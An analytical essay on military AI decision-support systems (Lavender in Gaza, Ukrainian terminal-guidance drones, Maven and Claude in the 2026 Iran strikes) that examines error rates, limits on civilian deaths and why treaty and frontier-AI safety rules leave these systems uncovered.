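The officers also contradict one another on how long this went on. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and that the army stopped it mainly to save bombs. Another, A., said the permissive limits on civilian deaths applied for most of the time he served. In a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that for "many, many months" the only supervision of the lists, apart from the estimate of civilian deaths, was checking that the targets were men. Many of the deaths occurred in the first six weeks, so the discrepancy matters less for estimating the death toll than for judging whether this was an emergency measure or settled policy.

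### What the reported figures add up to

Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people. If one in ten was a mistake, the list wrongly included 3,700 people.

That sum assumes that the sample's error rate held for the whole list. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 7 to 13 percent by chance alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The threshold for marking someone as a Hamas operative matters more. B. said that the number of people marked peaked at 37,000 and changed with how broadly the army defined an operative. With a broad definition, Lavender started marking police officers and civil defence workers. A list made at a low threshold probably contained a larger share of mistakes than the sample did.

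The error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as a mistake. According to an officer who worked with the data scientists, the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified. The 3,700 are people on a list and can't be read as a death toll, because nobody has published how many of the marked people the air force attacked. Campaigners sometimes present the error rate as more authoritative than it is. ForcesWatch, for example, attributes it to the Israeli military's "own submissions", but it comes from anonymous officers describing an internal check.

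At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take about 206 hours, or 21 hours each for ten officers. At an hour per name, the same ten would have needed about fifteen months of eight-hour days without a day off. These figures assume that B.'s pace was typical and that someone reviewed every name exactly once. They exclude the later step of estimating civilian deaths. A longer review would not have helped much if the officer checked only whether the target was a man. According to B., the most common error occurred when a fighter gave his phone to a son or brother, who would also pass that check.

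The limit on civilian deaths is the easiest figure to misuse. Two officers said that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and Abraham says that The New York Times later confirmed the higher number. Multiplying the 37,000 people on the list by 20 gives 740,000 deaths, nearly a third of Gaza's population, but Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks. The limit was therefore not an average. Some houses held few people, many of those on the list were never bombed, and the limit changed over time. B. recalled that it fell from 15 to 5 after the first week and later rose again.

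### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter that carries explosives and sends video to a pilot. Russian jamming can cut the radio link before the drone arrives. Terminal guidance is meant to let the drone continue without the link. The pilot finds a target on the screen and locks onto it, and software on the drone then tracks that object in the camera's picture and steers towards it. According to *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026), the software works in the last several hundred metres before impact.

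With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target, whereas an autonomous weapon would select its own. But once the link to the pilot is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a soldier drops his rifle or an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March that drones with AI guidance were three or four times as likely to hit as remotely piloted ones. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* recounts that a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that manually flown drones were hitting their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time. The multiplier cannot hold everywhere, since four times 50 percent would exceed 100 percent, but it is possible where the initial hit rate is lower. For example, a pilot who hits one time in five under heavy jamming might hit three or four times in five with guidance. Pilots' accounts fit this explanation.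 The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* quotes one who told Reuters that he had struck what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and that there was "absolutely no way" he would have reached it without the software.

However, an article in Euromaidan Press from around 2025 reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison, and developers and armies both have reasons to advertise success. Guidance appears to help a great deal against jamming, but the evidence is too weak to say by how much.

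Ukraine has adopted AI-guided drones quickly. Breaking Defense reported that about 10,000 of the drones Ukraine bought, or half a percent, were AI-guided. It also cited an analyst's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. According to Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, large-scale use began with short-range quadcopters in 2025 and spread to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

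There is much less evidence that drones choose human targets for themselves. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones using machine learning still needed an operator for jobs such as identifying the target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published the same year by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, describes the use of AI as partial and adds that Ukraine's military calls almost any unmanned system "autonomous". Programmers in Ukraine's National Guard broadly agreed in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. One spoke of "task-level autonomy", while another said that both sides already had more advanced capabilities but did not use them widely.

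Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an account by the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, made public in June 2026. Kokhanovskyy said that around mid-2024, ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers, with no person involved in the decision to attack. Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially has no such weapons. The account is weak evidence because it rests on one man who develops drones, but the official position is not strong evidence against it either. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine also prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception, a rule that is hard to reconcile with what its drones do every day.

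The technology for such an attack seems to exist. Varenikova (2026) reported in The New York Times that same month that AI systems in Ukraine could identify enemy vehicles on their own and that some could single out soldiers. But in many drone attacks described as autonomous, AI does not choose people as targets. Varenikova also described interceptors that had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones, which have nobody aboard. In September 2026 a Russian security source said that most Ukrainian drones striking inside Russia flew to their targets autonomously. According to the defence publisher Janes, the source meant that they followed preset routes, so a person had decided where they would go before takeoff.

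### Maven, Claude and the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is the source of much of what is publicly known about it. Maven puts intelligence from many sources on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone images. An analyst can check the label and select a target, and the software then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by factors such as distance, fuel and time. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

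AI seems to speed up targeting, at least in exercises. CSIS quotes an assessment of drills in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000. This comparison measures staffing and speed, but not whether the targets were correct.

Claude's part is less clear. CSIS explains that language models let analysts question the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an add-on, since Maven's main functions predate language models, and that it does not directly recommend targets. Other reports suggest a larger role. According to Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command had used Claude for "target identification",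 among other things. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises a Washington Post report that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But the Post was describing Maven and Claude together, so its report does not show which of them did what. At the time, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over the terms on which the military could use the model.

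Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites senior officials as saying that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI could do hours or even days of work in seconds, and that people would always make the final decision to shoot, RTÉ reported. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed, according to Al-Monitor's *AI war* (2026).

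#### One target every 86 seconds

Critics often cite the pace of strikes in the first two days. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), signed by more than 200 groups and individuals, says that Israel and the United States reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets within 48 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

The figure is sound as long as it covers both countries. ABC News' *US-Israeli strikes on Iran* (2026) attributes it to the two militaries and gives the American share as more than 1,250. JNS's *Israeli Air Force jets drop 2,500 munitions on 600-plus Iranian targets* (2026) reports that the Israeli air force had counted more than 600 by 2 March. Together, these make at least 1,850. Some retellings, such as JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards*, present all the targets as American. The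 United States alone took about four days to strike nearly 2,000, according to Cooper's statement in The New Region's *US says struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran since Saturday* (2026).

But 86 seconds is the average gap between targets, not the time anyone spent deciding on one. Many crews attacked at once, and planners had chosen many of the targets long before. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described months and in some cases years of planning "against this particular target set" (quoted in IANS, *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*). Lappin (2026), in *‘Most targets struck in Iran were developed after June war’*, reported that Israel had prepared most of its targets since its previous war with Iran in June 2025. If twenty teams had spent six months preparing 2,000 targets, each team would have had nearly two days per target, and the air forces could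 still have struck them all in 48 hours.

The pace of strikes also varied too much for software alone to explain it. The Jerusalem Post (2026) counted 900 targets struck by American forces on the first day, 300 on the second and 500 on the third. Maven's performance presumably did not drop and recover that quickly, so aircraft, missiles, weather and the order of the plan are likelier explanations.

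Comparisons with older wars don't help much either. The US had more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But according to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), the US military described that day's firepower as about double that of the first day in Iraq in 2003. Both can be true, because the first figure is for targets and the second is for firepower, and a single target may take several bombs.

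None of this shows that AI contributed little. Planners may have used it throughout the months of preparation, and the pace stayed high after the opening days. The White House counted more than 13,000 American targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A military that keeps finding targets at that rate probably has help from software. Determining how much it helped would require records of how planners found each target and how long they spent checking it.

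#### The school in Minab

On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. According to the Pentagon's preliminary findings, which Defense One cites from The New York Times, the building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency missed the change, and the school remained a target.

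Defense One concludes that Maven moved the process along faster than people could check it, which is plausible, but the findings do not prove it. The wrong entry was about ten years old, so slower methods had also failed to catch it. Nothing public shows that Maven or Claude suggested the school as a target, or that a planner relied on either when approving it. The case does show that software working from an outdated database can speed an old mistake through to a strike without malfunctioning.

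### Software, permissive rules and civilian deaths

Civilian deaths in a bombing campaign equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians killed per strike. Software like Lavender mainly affects the number of strikes, by supplying more targets, although its mistakes also add civilians to the target list. The average killed per strike depends more on rules that people set, such as whether to bomb a man at home, which bomb to use and how many of his neighbours can be nearby.

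Airwars published enough figures in March 2026 to compare five campaigns. The last column divides its civilian deaths by its declared targets.

| Campaign | Declared targets | Targets per day | Civilian deaths | Civilian deaths per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, first month, 2023 | about 14,300 (projected from 23 days) | 478 | more than 6,000 | about 42 |
| Lebanon, first day of escalation, September 2024 | 1,600 | 1,600 | at least 271 | about 17 |
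| Yemen, 52 days, 2025 | more than 1,000 | about 20 | at least 258 | about 26 |
| Iran, 12 days, June 2025 | 900 | 75 | more than 200 | about 22 |
| Iran, first four days, 2026 | about 4,000 | 1,000 | more than 1,100 | about 28 |

These ratios are crude because armies count targets in different ways, most of the death tolls are minimums, and the toll for Iran in 2026 comes from HRANA, an Iranian rights group. Even so, speed does not seem to make each strike deadlier. The fastest day of bombing had the lowest ratio, and the American campaign in Yemen, at about 20 targets a day, had nearly the same ratio as the one in Iran at 1,000 a day. Airwars warns against predicting civilian harm from the number of targets, and lists population density, rules of engagement and the quality of intelligence among the factors that affect it.

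Gaza has the highest ratio, and the Israeli officers' testimony suggests why. People decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target whatever his rank, to bomb him at home, to use unguided bombs and to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths. An American general who had helped run the campaign against the Islamic State said that the usual limit there for a low-level commander was zero civilian deaths, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command. B. said that when his own army lowered its limit to five, attacking became "really difficult", because officers could not bomb a house while the whole family was home. The stricter rule prevented some strikes even though Lavender was still supplying names.

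But the permissive rules also depended on the software. B. said that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior operatives or know who they were. A decision to bomb all of them at home would have had little effect without a way to identify tens of thousands of people. If Lavender made thousands of extra strikes possible, it raised the death toll even if each strike was no deadlier than before. This is probably the best argument that AI increased civilian deaths in Gaza, but it depends on what the army would have done without Lavender, which nobody knows. The army might have bombed fewer homes, or just as many with poorer information. One officer considered bombing junior operatives more ethical than bombing the high-rises that the air force flattened for "deterrence". B., who had lost people on October 7, trusted a statistical program more than a soldier who had lost a friend two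 days earlier.

Even less is public about Iran. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* reports Claude's use alongside a promise by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, of "no stupid rules of engagement". Permissive rules and new software therefore arrived together in this war as well, and nobody outside the two militaries can separate their effects. The question has hardly come up for Ukraine, because the published evidence is about strikes on soldiers, vehicles and other drones.

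Israel's claim that the Gospel reduces civilian casualties is no easier to test. Investigators would need to know, for each strike, which program suggested the target, what score or evidence supported it, how many deaths the army expected and how many people died. Some of those records may not exist. The officers told Abraham that, to save time, the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets, including whether the intended man was among the dead.

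## Why AI decision-support systems fall outside both agendas

Disarmament campaigners have sought a treaty on autonomous weapon systems since 2013, while catastrophic-risk advocates favour rules that mostly concern the most capable AI models. The treaty would not cover Lavender, Ukraine's guided drones or the language model in Maven, and the rules on AI models barely apply to them. International humanitarian law still applies to every attack, whatever software helped to plan it, so the gap is in the rules that governments and companies have written specifically for AI.

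### Three systems and one definition

The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as systems that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" (quoted in Bode 2025, *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*). A system therefore meets the definition only if it is a weapon that both selects the target and applies the force, with no human intervention after activation.

| Part of the definition | Classifier that lists suspects | Drone that follows a target its pilot chose | Language model that ranks targets |
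|---|---|---|---|
| It is a weapon | No | Yes | No |
| It selects the target | Arguably, if the officer adds nothing | No, the pilot does | Partly, by ordering the options |
| It applies force | No, an aircraft does | Yes | No |
| Nobody intervenes after activation | No, an officer approves each name | Yes, once the radio link fails | No, a person orders the strike |

Campaigners could try to bring the classifier within the definition by treating the software, the phone tracker and the bomber as a single weapon. That combined weapon would still fall outside the definition, because an officer approves the target's name and a pilot releases the bomb. The exclusion would then depend entirely on those two acts, however little thought the officer and pilot give them.

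The drone comes closest because it fails only the selection criterion. Nobody can stop it over the last 500 metres, which take only 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. But if smoke briefly hides the tank and the tracker locks on to an ambulance instead, the software has determined who dies, and a lawyer could call that either a malfunction or a selection.

States disagree about whether the definition should include the word "identify". According to Bruun and colleagues, India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, and warn that dropping "identify" could extend the definition to guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it. A drone with terminal guidance works much like a guided missile, so a government that buys many such drones has a reason to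 prefer the narrower wording.

Loitering munitions are harder to classify. These are expendable aircraft that hover over an area until they find something to attack. The anti-personnel models that Bode examined can hover for between 15 minutes and six hours. Soldiers who launch one do not yet know exactly what it will hit. Most manufacturers say that a person supervises or authorises the attack, but many of the aircraft seem able to attack without one. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 as having both autonomous and manual modes. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used it autonomously in 2020, and STM answered that an operator fully controls its missions. If an aircraft has both modes, whether it is an autonomous weapon depends on a software setting, and an investigator may be unable to tell from the wreckage which mode the operator chose.

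Of all decision-support systems, a language model that ranks targets is the least like a weapon, but it can still have a large effect on who gets attacked. If planners have 500 possible targets and enough aircraft to attack 50, a person who reviews the model's top 50 decides on each of those but never looks at the other 450.

A better result at the Review Conference in November 2026 would not have changed this. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that EU diplomats named Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey among the other states resisting binding rules. If all these states had accepted binding rules, the treaty would still have been about autonomous weapons, and an army could have kept using Lavender.

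### When approval becomes empty

Having a person involved in the decision does not guarantee control, as armies have known for decades from air defence. Bode describes crews who have nothing useful to do for long periods and then have a couple of seconds to decide whether to fire. Bode counts such problems among the factors behind the shooting down of three airliners between 1988 and 2020 and two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003.

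An officer's approval lowers the error rate only if the officer is more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a right one. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommended names are wrong. An officer who rejects half of the wrong names and none of the right ones approves 95, of which 5 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to about 5. An officer who rejects one name in five at random removes more names, 20 in all, but the error rate stays at 10 percent because 8 of the remaining 80 are wrong.

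Automation bias makes an officer's approval meaningless when the officer would give the same answer whether or not the recommendation is right. More time helps only if the officer has something better to check than the target's sex. A useful check requires evidence that did not come from the program and superiors who will accept a refusal. Bode adds that people also have an action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing, which makes refusal even harder.

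An army could add known mistakes to a target list and count how many its officers catch, much as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons among the real scans. No results from such a test are public for Lavender or Maven.

### Shany's red herring

In *Red Herring, Meaningful Human Control and the Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate* (March 2024), the international lawyer Yuval Shany uses these difficulties to object to the disarmament agenda itself. He observes that armies were already using tools like the Gospel, often on a large scale and with lethal results, while there was only one alleged case of an autonomous weapon in operational use. The tools raise much the same questions about control and accountability, because the speed and data capacity that armies want from them also make them impossible for an officer to review. A commander involved in an American command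 network then under development said that parts of it would work in microseconds. Yet diplomats gave most of their attention to killer robots, which Shany calls "somewhat of a red herring".

Shany would give less legal weight to how autonomous a machine is and more to how soldiers use it. That would mean assessing a system's effects before and after use, restricting it in some situations, and deciding in advance who is accountable for mistakes.

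Part of this is out of date because armies have reportedly used more weapons that strike without human intervention since 2024. Shany also notes that states are reluctant to give up powerful weapons they already have, which is one of the better reasons for banning autonomous weapons before armies depend on them. But Shany is right that the debate about human control can mislead. This happens when diplomats ask whether a person approved the strike but not whether the approval could have changed anything.

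The complaint has the same form as the distraction argument, except that killer robots are now the futuristic danger. Shany even quotes Geoffrey Hinton, from the existential-risk side of the debate, and applies to targeting software his remark that less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones.

Shany also doubts that states will extend the proposed rules on autonomous weapons to tools their armies already use. In 2023 Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the head of the Red Cross called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, including those based on machine learning. Applied to decision support, that standard would probably have ruled out Lavender. The UN and the Red Cross renewed their appeal in August 2026, warning that "the risks have intensified" (Keaten 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*), but they again called for rules on autonomous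 weapons.

### What catastrophic-risk rules test for

AI companies have adopted frontier safety frameworks, which are internal rules for finding and reducing severe, large-scale risks from their most capable models. The European Union has tried to make these frameworks more uniform with a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. According to Bruun and colleagues, the code directs developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks by default: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it.

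The code does not cover purpose-built classifiers or the tracking software on a drone, because neither is a general-purpose model. Both also fall far below the thresholds in the law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Training a classifier with a million adjustable parameters on a record for each of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and repeating this a hundred times, would take about 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations at the usual estimate of six per parameter per record. That is roughly one seven-billionth of the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, but an intelligence unit that writes its own software has no revenue.

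These rules do cover language models such as Claude. But a developer could test its model for all four risks, find nothing alarming, and sell it to an army that uses it to rank targets. Tests for dangerous capabilities are designed to detect models that are too capable. A model that produces a false coordinate or relies on an outdated database is dangerous because it does its job badly, and those errors would not bring it closer to a threshold for biological or cyber risk.

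The scale of harm does not explain why decision-support systems are left out. The Californian law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The missile that hit the school in Minab killed more than 170. No public evidence shows that a language model put the school on the target list, but even if one had, the law would probably not count this as a catastrophic risk. The model must also help make a weapon of mass destruction, evade its developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or something like murder without meaningful human oversight. Planners would say that their approval was the oversight. Officers' approval similarly keeps Lavender outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Californian law also exempts lawful activity of the federal government.

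Companies' acceptable-use policies once partly covered decision-support systems. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, recount that OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but still forbade using its models to develop weapons. In February 2025 Google deleted its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A ban on weapons alone can still allow a program that recommends targets, so OpenAI's narrower rule has much the same gap as the proposed treaty.

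### Military exclusions in AI law

Broader AI laws might have helped, since many of them address ordinary harms such as discrimination and error, but they exclude military uses. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy excludes national defence and does not oblige states to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

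The EU gave its reason for this in the preamble to the AI Act, which calls public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. European lawmakers thus left decision-support systems to international law, but the main talks on new international law in this field, held in Geneva, are about autonomous weapons. Yet the EU has been more willing to promote military AI. Bruun and colleagues note that its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 names defence as one of 11 sectors in which it wants faster adoption.

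Scientific advice has similar limits. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, covers general-purpose AI, which leaves out purpose-built classifiers. The January 2025 edition looks beyond extinction and covers bias, unreliability, privacy and jobs as well as biological attacks and loss of control. Its discussion of unreliable models would be relevant to a model that ranks targets, but the report does not treat military targeting as a separate risk. The UN's new 40-member scientific panel on AI has a mandate limited to non-military uses.

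Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), lawyers at the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, argue in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that separating military from civilian AI rules makes little sense when armies and civilians use the same models from the same companies. They want states to build military rules on the principles already in the AI Act, the Council of Europe convention and a 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI and human rights. States could borrow those principles but could not simply apply the texts, because the two European ones exclude defence and the resolution covers only non-military AI.

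The lawyers' argument about data is stronger. A list of suspects starts with surveillance, often years before a strike, and human rights law protects privacy in both peace and war. A court could therefore ask whether an army had any lawful basis for collecting millions of people's phone records, and it would not first have to decide whether the software was a weapon.

### AI Now's case for safety assurance

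The AI Now Institute sees this as a failure of the AI safety field, whose conversation "remains silent on arguably the most high-stake risks". It also complains that developers excuse the known faults of today's systems by pointing to what later ones may be able to do.

Its remedy is safety assurance, which engineers use to justify trusting a system whose failure could kill people. The developer first specifies what the system is for and how often it may fail. Independent assessors then test that claim under actual conditions of use, and nobody deploys the system until the evidence supports the claim. A general score for a model's abilities can't replace this testing, because a model that is good enough to summarise reports may not be good enough to choose a building to bomb.

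Suppose an army claimed that fewer than one in 100 names on its list was wrong. To support that with 95 percent confidence, assessors could check about 300 randomly chosen names and would have to find no mistakes. About one in ten of Lavender's names was reportedly wrong, so it would have failed. Assessors would also have needed a fixed definition of a militant and a fresh sample whenever officers lowered the threshold.

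Only people with an interest in deploying a system can currently evaluate it, because companies keep their training data secret and armies classify how they use the software. The institute concludes that there is a strong case for a moratorium on military uses of AI until there is adequate evidence of safety.

"Silent" is too strong for the field as a whole, because the Future of Life Institute has campaigned against AI weapons since 2015, but it is close to accurate for the frameworks and tests described above. The moratorium is harder to judge because it depends on who should bear the burden of proof. AI Now places that burden on the army, as regulators do with aircraft makers. An army could answer that it will bomb with or without the software, and that nobody has ever required its human analysts to pass such a test. That reply is fair if the software replaces analysts at the same number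 of strikes, but much weaker if it makes possible thousands of strikes that the analysts could never have prepared.

### Attempts to close the gap

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI, with a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The secretary-general received 49 submissions, 31 of them from states, whereas 73 states had contributed to a similar report on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold an informal exchange on military AI. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against.

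The exchange took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. Joris and colleagues add that Israel and most of the large technology companies took no active part, and that the organisers gave only one hour of the three days to proposals for new rules. Participants agreed on little except that discussions should continue.

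Acheson had already sent the secretary-general the most sweeping answer in April 2025, arguing on behalf of WILPF that governance cannot restrain developers' pursuit of profit and power and that states should prohibit all military use of AI. Under such a ban, nobody would need to define where a support tool ends and a weapon begins. But the ban would also cover software that schedules truck repairs or intercepts incoming missiles, and few armies would give up either. States would find it easier to agree on a ban limited to targeting, but agreement would still be difficult.

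Governments friendlier to military AI have preferred the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a call to action. The United States launched a separate political declaration at about the same time, and 51 countries had signed it by November. According to Erskine and Miller, that declaration is mostly about weapons. A second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a *Blueprint for Action* that 61 states supported. The blueprint extends to intelligence and command, so it covers decision support, but it is not binding. Erskine and Miller also note that hardly anyone has proposed limits on AI that advises leaders on whether to start a war.

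Stop Killer Robots has followed this wider debate without changing its main demand. Its *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) criticises decision-support systems, including those used by Israel in Gaza and by the United States in Iraq and Syria, but its "key next step" for states is still a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2026) went further in a press release on the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026. It dismissed the guidelines it expected from the meeting as unenforceable and wanted states to put other military AI under "the same legal scrutiny" as autonomous weapons.

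The joint statement on AI in warfare from the spring of 2026 deals with the gap most directly. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, a copy of the text with its signatories, has these demands:

- Companies should not sell, transfer or service decision-support systems for military kill chains or for targeting people.
- They should also withhold other decision-support tools, including language models, from military decision-making until real accountability and meaningful human control are possible.
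- They should refuse contracts with armies or armed groups that may be violating international law.
- States should stop using AI in military targeting and disclose how they now use it in hostilities.

These demands clearly cover the classifier and the language model. The drone is less certain, because targeting arguably ended when the pilot made the choice. The statement also rejects the usual remedy, a "human in the loop", on the grounds that it makes AI in military decisions seem normal while officers go on approving whatever the software suggests.

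Access Now lists 137 organisations and 165 individuals as signatories. The organisations include Stop Killer Robots, WILPF, Article 36, Mines Action Canada and Norwegian People's Aid, and the individuals include Elke Schwarz and Ray Acheson. Twenty-one people at Google DeepMind and seven at OpenAI signed in a personal capacity, but no signatory gave Anthropic as an employer. One of the DeepMind signatories, Alexander Turner, is known for mathematical work on why AI systems might seek power, so at least one researcher on loss of control saw no conflict between the two concerns. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are not on the list, but the AI Now Institute isn't either, so an organisation's absence is weak evidence of its views.

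The demands on companies may be easier to meet than those on states, but a company's refusal has limited effect. The statement cites reports that Google and Amazon suspended their usual terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government. Once an army has the software, the seller may have little say in how officers use it.

### Could the same tools protect civilians?

Many governments take the opposite view from the critics. In submissions to the UN secretary-general, they credited military AI with greater accuracy, fewer errors than people make, and in some cases better protection of civilians. Israel makes the same claim for its Gospel targeting system.

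A respectable legal argument supports allowing some uses of AI in targeting. The duty of precaution requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target and limit harm to civilians, and software can expand what is feasible. In Minab, for example, a program that compared old and new satellite images of every building on the target list might have flagged the fence between the school and the neighbouring base. If an army had such a program and did not run it, lawyers could reasonably ask whether it had taken all feasible precautions. A complete ban on AI in targeting would forbid this use unless its drafters made an exception.

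Access Now and the other signatories answer that actual deployments have made war more destructive, and that their concern extends beyond malfunctions to how these systems change military operations. Their evidence that AI caused the destruction is weaker than this suggests, because permissive rules arrived together with the software in both Gaza and Iran. But their point about operations holds even for a tool that works well. Suppose an army strikes 100 targets, 10 of them by mistake. If new software halves the error rate to 5 percent but also lets the army strike 300 targets, the army will make 15 mistakes instead of 10.

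The disagreement therefore depends on whether armies use the time that software saves them to check each target more carefully or to find more targets. The Israeli officers described using it to find more targets. A commander who wanted more careful checks could impose them with a simple rule, such as a daily limit on how many names each officer may approve.

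## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present military harms?

The rules that governments and companies have written for AI barely touch the software that helped to choose targets in Gaza and Iran. One explanation for this neglect is the distraction argument, which says that warnings about extinction use up attention that the people harmed by present systems need. Applied to war, it has four premises:

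1. Attention, money and political time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large share of them.
3. Without that talk, the same share would go to the harm that armies do with AI.
4. That harm deserves it more.

The third premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe a world in which people never talked about extinction. The fourth is a judgement about importance. Someone who rejects only the fourth premise can agree that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from Gaza and still think the shift is justified.

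### Which versions mention weapons

Most people who argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms have non-military harms in mind. Joy Buolamwini wrote in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her book *Unmasking AI* mentions lethal weapons, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that the book moves from weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without clearly separating them.

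Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that treating future disasters as calculable "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today". Their examples of present harm are election misinformation, discrimination, the spread of data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommends that policymakers and researchers focus most of their effort on more urgent risks, especially while resources are shrinking. It does not discuss military AI. *AI and the falling sky*, an academic version of the argument, is mainly about sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly.

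Two magazine articles give priority to AI's use in war. Jacobin's *Israel’s War Crimes in Gaza Show the Real Danger of AI*, from July 2024, contrasts Gaza with "a sci-fi scenario where machines take over". Current Affairs' *“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, by an AI researcher, describes Lavender, Where's Daddy? and Ukraine's drones, and calls rogue superintelligence the field's "favorite dystopian danger fantasy". But the researcher is also impatient with work on biased chatbots, which is close to what AlgorithmWatch wants people to discuss. In the researcher's view, extinction is only one of several subjects that draw attention away from war.

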